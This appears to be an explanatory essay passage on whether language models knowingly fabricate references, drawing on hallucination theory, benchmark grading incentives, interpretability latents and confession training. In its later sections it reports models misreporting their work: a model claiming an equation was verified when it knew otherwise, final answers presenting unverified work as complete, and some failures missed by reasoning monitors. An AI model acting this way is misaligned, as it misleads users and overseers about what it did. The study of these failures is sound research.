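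Remembering related works doesn't necessarily help a model recognize a fabricated reference. Agrawal and colleagues found that many fabricated titles look like combinations of real ones. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could combine a real title that ends in "for Grid Computing" with another real title, "Access Control in Cloud Computing". A model that remembers both still can't infer that the combined title is fabricated, because a researcher could easily have written a paper with that title.

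### Why a good judge can be a bad writer

The fourth premise assumes that a model able to judge references could also have written better ones. Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Agrawal, later studied the relation between judging and writing mathematically. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a base model, meaning one trained only to imitate text, and use its probabilities as a judge. The judge accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but false texts. Half of the judge's test consists of valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half of false texts drawn evenly from all the possible ones. Then

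share of generated texts that are false ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

Suppose a topic has 1,000 plausible titles, ten real and 990 fabricated, and the training text mentions the ten real ones equally often. The judge's cut-off is 1/990, or about 0.1%. The table shows three ways a model might divide its probability among the titles.

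| Probabilities | Judge's error rate | δ | Lower bound on fabrication | Actual fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six real titles 10% each, the other 994 titles share 40% | 20% | 0 | 39% | 39.8% |
| Ten real titles 5% each, one fabricated title 50% | 0.05% | 0 | none | 50% |
| Ten real titles 5% each, 990 fabricated titles share 50% | 0% | 0.5 | none | 50% |

A model that has learned only six of the ten real titles classifies titles poorly, so it has to fabricate. It wrongly rejects the other four real titles and accepts no fabricated ones, which gives an error rate of 20%. The bound is 2 × 0.20 − 10/990, or 0.39.

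The relation doesn't hold in reverse. The model with one favourite fabrication misjudges only one of 990 fabricated titles, so its judge is right 99.95% of the time, but half the titles it writes are fabricated. This happens because the test draws each false title equally often, while the model keeps writing the false title to which it assigns the highest probability. A self-check is harder because it uses the titles the model wrote. On those, the same probabilities would have an AUC of 0, since the fabricated title outranks every real one.

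The model that spreads half its probability over 990 fabricated titles best fits the idea that the fault lies in generation. Each fabricated title has a probability of 0.05%, so the judge rejects them all, but a random draw still picks one of them half the time. A program that refused every title below the cut-off would eliminate the fabrications without retraining the model.

But this pattern should be unusual in a base model because it requires a large δ. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, rescaling the probabilities of the accepted texts would improve the model's predictions, so ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. Later training can undo this. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

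The classifier in this theorem checks whether a model gives a text a probability above a cut-off. Asking a chatbot whether a work exists is a different test, so we can't use GPT-4's AUC of 0.887 in the formula. A model might give a fabricated title a high probability and still answer "no" when asked whether the work exists.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthday questions in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next item will be new to the model, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. With a billion training examples, the exact bound in this case is 18.9%.

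Author lists are less arbitrary than birthdays, since the subject of a paper suggests who might have written it. But most papers have few citations, so many of their author lists probably appear rarely or never in the training text. A model that invents authors for such a paper has no record of the right names to report.

### Grading that rewards guessing

A model could still answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because the usual tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than declining would.

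Grading by accuracy alone can mislead, as the results of two small OpenAI models show. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, without web access, o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini therefore declined about half the questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If one point were added for each correct answer and subtracted for each wrong one, o4-mini would average −0.51 points per question and GPT-5-thinking-mini −0.04.

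Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining scores zero. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. (Their paper gives it as two, but their formula gives three.) An answer with a 75% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as declining. An answer with a 30% chance has an expected score of −1.8, so the model would do better to decline.

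This argument concerns incentives. It does not rest on an experiment that trained models under the two kinds of grading and compared how often they fabricate. If it is correct, it explains how a model could have useful information about its own uncertainty and not express it. Being uncertain about a reference is different from knowing that it is fabricated. A model may give a title a 30% chance of being correct and write it without expressing that doubt, and the title may turn out to be real.

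The grading argument also affects the fifth premise, that the model had a chance to express doubt. Agrawal and colleagues told the models to output only the titles, which left no room for comment. A model could have broken the format or listed fewer titles, but its failure to do so is weak evidence that it was hiding doubt. Naboulsi's models fabricated even when the prompt invited them to abstain, which is more informative.

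### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal signals that lead a model to decline. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of components:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant.

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a, called a latent, measures how strongly that direction is present. For any token, most latents are zero, which makes it easier to see what the others respond to.

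Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, some latents were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones. In the smaller model, the main "unknown" latent responds to the film title "20 Angry Men", while the main "known" latent responds to "12 Angry Men". This is encouraging for references, since many fabricated titles are close to real ones.

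To test whether the model uses these latents, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" latent made the model decline nearly every question. When they altered the model's parameters so that it could no longer write to that latent's direction, it declined far less often. Effects on the larger Gemma model and on Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

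These interventions help answer the objection that a probe may detect something the model doesn't use. Strengthening the latent is the less convincing test, because the added vector was about twice as large as the model's ordinary activations and could have disrupted other computations. Removing the direction doesn't have this problem, and it made the model decline less often, which suggests that the model normally uses the signal to decide whether to answer.

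When Ferrando and colleagues asked the same model "Are you sure you know" a given film, song or other name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the latents shifted these answers only slightly. So a model can have a fairly reliable internal signal that it lacks information about a name, use that signal when deciding whether to answer a factual question, and still wrongly say that it knows the name.

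This is not quite a signal of fabrication, however. A real film counts as unknown if the model gets every fact about it wrong. Recognition also doesn't guarantee that the stored facts are right. In *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up experiment in several languages, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Changing the recognition signals still affected its answer, even though the stored fact was wrong.

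### A real paper with the wrong author

The signal can also fail because part of a question is familiar. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) traced what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They replaced part of the model with a more readable approximation that uses 30 million features, which are similar to latents, and followed how each feature influenced the output. They then checked their findings by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

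Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features in Haiku that seems to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress this group. Haiku therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

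In one of their examples, Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not write it. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, Haiku responded that it could not confidently name one.

Lindsey and colleagues found that several "known answer" features were weakly active in the Karpathy prompt, and that suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Their explanation is that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, which turned off its default to decline even though it did not know which papers he had written.

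If this is right, the mechanism that should have registered Haiku's ignorance failed because it responded to the name instead of the requested fact. Haiku wasn't concealing a judgement that the answer was false. It might still have named the paper's real authors if asked, since the paper is so well known, but Lindsey and colleagues do not report trying this. Something similar may happen when a user asks for papers on a popular subject. The model's familiarity with the subject could stop it from declining even if it remembers few specific papers.

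The evidence for this mechanism comes from a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. They also made large changes compared with the features' natural activity, and some did not work as expected. For example, strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. The features they found are probably only part of the mechanism.

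### Whether the information was there in time

A model that recognises a problem in a finished reference may not have had this information while writing it. Only the last word of GPT-4's enterprise modelling title was wrong, so the model had nothing to reject until it wrote that word. At most, it could have indicated beforehand that the last word was doubtful.

The 2023 study also used new sessions for its direct queries. The model read the title as part of a question and computed new activations for it. A correct "no" shows that the model's parameters contain useful information, but the question may have helped the model retrieve it.

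There is some evidence of an earlier signal. Ferrando and colleagues examined activations at the end of the user's question, before the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model began its answer. Among questions the model did not decline, the best latent separated upcoming correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same latent responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. So the model's activations gave some indication that an answer would be wrong before the model began it, but the model still answered.

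That signal is moderate, and it concerns questions with one right answer. When a user asks for papers on a topic, the model has no particular title to assess at the start. The probes that Obeso and colleagues ran come closer to what the third premise requires, because they flag doubtful names and citations as the model produces them. Their results suggest that information about whether a reference is doubtful is often available by the time the reference is complete, but they don't show that it was available before the model committed to the title.

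### Reasoning that admits a false claim

The most direct evidence that a model knows a reference is fabricated would be a statement to that effect in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. If a model writes in its reasoning that a title is made up and then presents the title as real in its answer, it had the information before it answered, in a form it could use.

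OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took. In 2025, OpenAI ran an automated monitor over the reasoning of two models in a large set of conversations resembling real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. On a separate set of labelled conversations, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive responses, and 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% figure depends on how common deception was in the labelled set, so it may not apply to real use.

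These totals combine many kinds of deception, some of them minor, so they don't show how often a model knowingly invents a reference. The only kind more common in GPT-5-thinking than in o3 was deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. In many of these cases the model had no relevant source, and omitting the citation was surely better than inventing one.

OpenAI also tested the models on questions about charts after removing the images, and o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time. GPT-5-thinking did so 9% of the time, after training that rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete such tasks. Training can therefore greatly change how often a model answers without the information it needs. However, a missing image is apparent from the prompt, while a request for references contains no sign of which papers the model has forgotten.

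OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a clearer case of awareness. While working on an internal research draft, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that an equation had been computed and verified, although "it knew it had not", according to a summary from an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. When challenged, the model found that the script had simply been given the expected result. "Knew" is the monitor's word, and OpenAI published only the summary. Still, this is much closer to a knowing false statement than anything in the studies of references.

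The model could also tell whether it had carried out a calculation from the text it was working from, which recorded its recent actions. For facts about the outside world, such as whether a paper exists, it has to rely on its memory.

The absence of such statements would not prove that a model was unaware. In tests with broken tools, OpenAI found cases where GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning noted that the tools were unavailable and even included a plan to disclose this, but the final answer presented unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases.

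OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often it would conceal uncertainty. The model concealed uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI tracks fabricated facts separately and describes their overall rate as very low, but the model that judges this category is known to be less precise.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own failures (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). After the model answers a user, it is asked for a confession, in which it lists what the answer should have achieved, states whether the answer did so, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty. Admitting a failure does not lower the reward for the original answer, so the model has no incentive to hide it.

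In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure is less reassuring if the model rarely misbehaved. It would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in only a tenth.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared the model's reports before and after training with an improved version of the method. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to identify the failure clearly, where before it had often said it was unsure. When it had not misbehaved, its reports changed little, so training did not simply make it readier to admit to anything. The model seems to have had information about its failures that it did not previously report.

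This is good evidence of latent knowledge about some kinds of misbehaviour, but fabricated references are a harder case. OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. The second reason applies to a model that writes a plausible title and has no sign that the work doesn't exist.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a model had to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. It put those numbers after the sentences without making sure they were right, and in its confession it admitted that the counts were wrong. It could discover this by recounting the words in the letter. A model cannot similarly discover that a work does not exist by rereading the reference to it.

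Barak and colleagues suggest that a confessing model may have an advantage over an outside judge because it can draw on the activations from its original answer. They had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's. Obeso and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this advantage, since the models they questioned also had their earlier activations available and still did much worse than probes.

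Barak and colleagues argue that honesty in a confession is the easiest way to earn the reward, because a model that cheated can point to the evidence. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that this holds only when a model admits to cheating. If the model reports that its answer is fine, checking the report is as hard as checking the answer. This is less of a problem when training on references, because a catalogue search can easily test the claim. A developer could reward accurate reports about references, though the model might then learn which kinds of title tend to be fabricated instead of learning to report what it remembers.

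### When "dishonest" fits

A fabricated reference can arise in three different situations, and the word "dishonest" suits them unequally.

In some cases the model has no information that separates the reference from a real one. This is likely for obscure papers and for plausible titles such as "A survey on [topic]". The bound on rarely mentioned facts and the fabricated titles that pass every self-check are both relevant here. The model isn't hiding anything about the work, so the reference is better described as unfounded than dishonest. It can still mislead, because a complete reference implies that the writer has a source. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) distinguishes text supported by evidence from text generated purely from learned patterns, and describes the failure as presenting the second kind as if it were the first.

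In other cases the model has relevant information, but generation does not use it. Most of the evidence on references is of this kind, including models that reject a title after writing it, probes that outperform the model's own answers, and filters that reduce fabrication without retraining. Haiku's answer about Karpathy may be another example. The information is usually a sign that the model can't recall the work or is uncertain about part of it. A person who could have noticed an error but didn't check would be careless rather than dishonest. The charge of dishonesty is fairer if training has taught the model to suppress doubts it could otherwise express, as the grading argument predicts. Even then, the model is concealing uncertainty rather than a belief that the work doesn't exist.

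"Dishonest" fits best when the model represents a reference as fabricated and asserts it anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol's claim about the equation seems to be such a case, although it concerned the model's own work rather than a reference. A successful probe can't establish this kind of dishonesty for references, because a signal that predicts fabrication need not function in the model as a judgement that the work is fabricated. A model's later "no" when asked whether the work exists can't establish it either, because the model may have made that judgement only when asked.

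Stronger evidence would come from reasoning that describes a title as invented before the answer presents it as real. Researchers would need to check that the model had not misunderstood the task, for instance as a request for example references. Where there is no written reasoning, they could give the model a clear option to mark references as unverified and a reason to use it, then strengthen the internal signal for an unknown work. If the model marked more references as unverified, the signal would be usable. If it still had that option but kept asserting references it had just identified as invented, it would be hard to call this a failure of memory.
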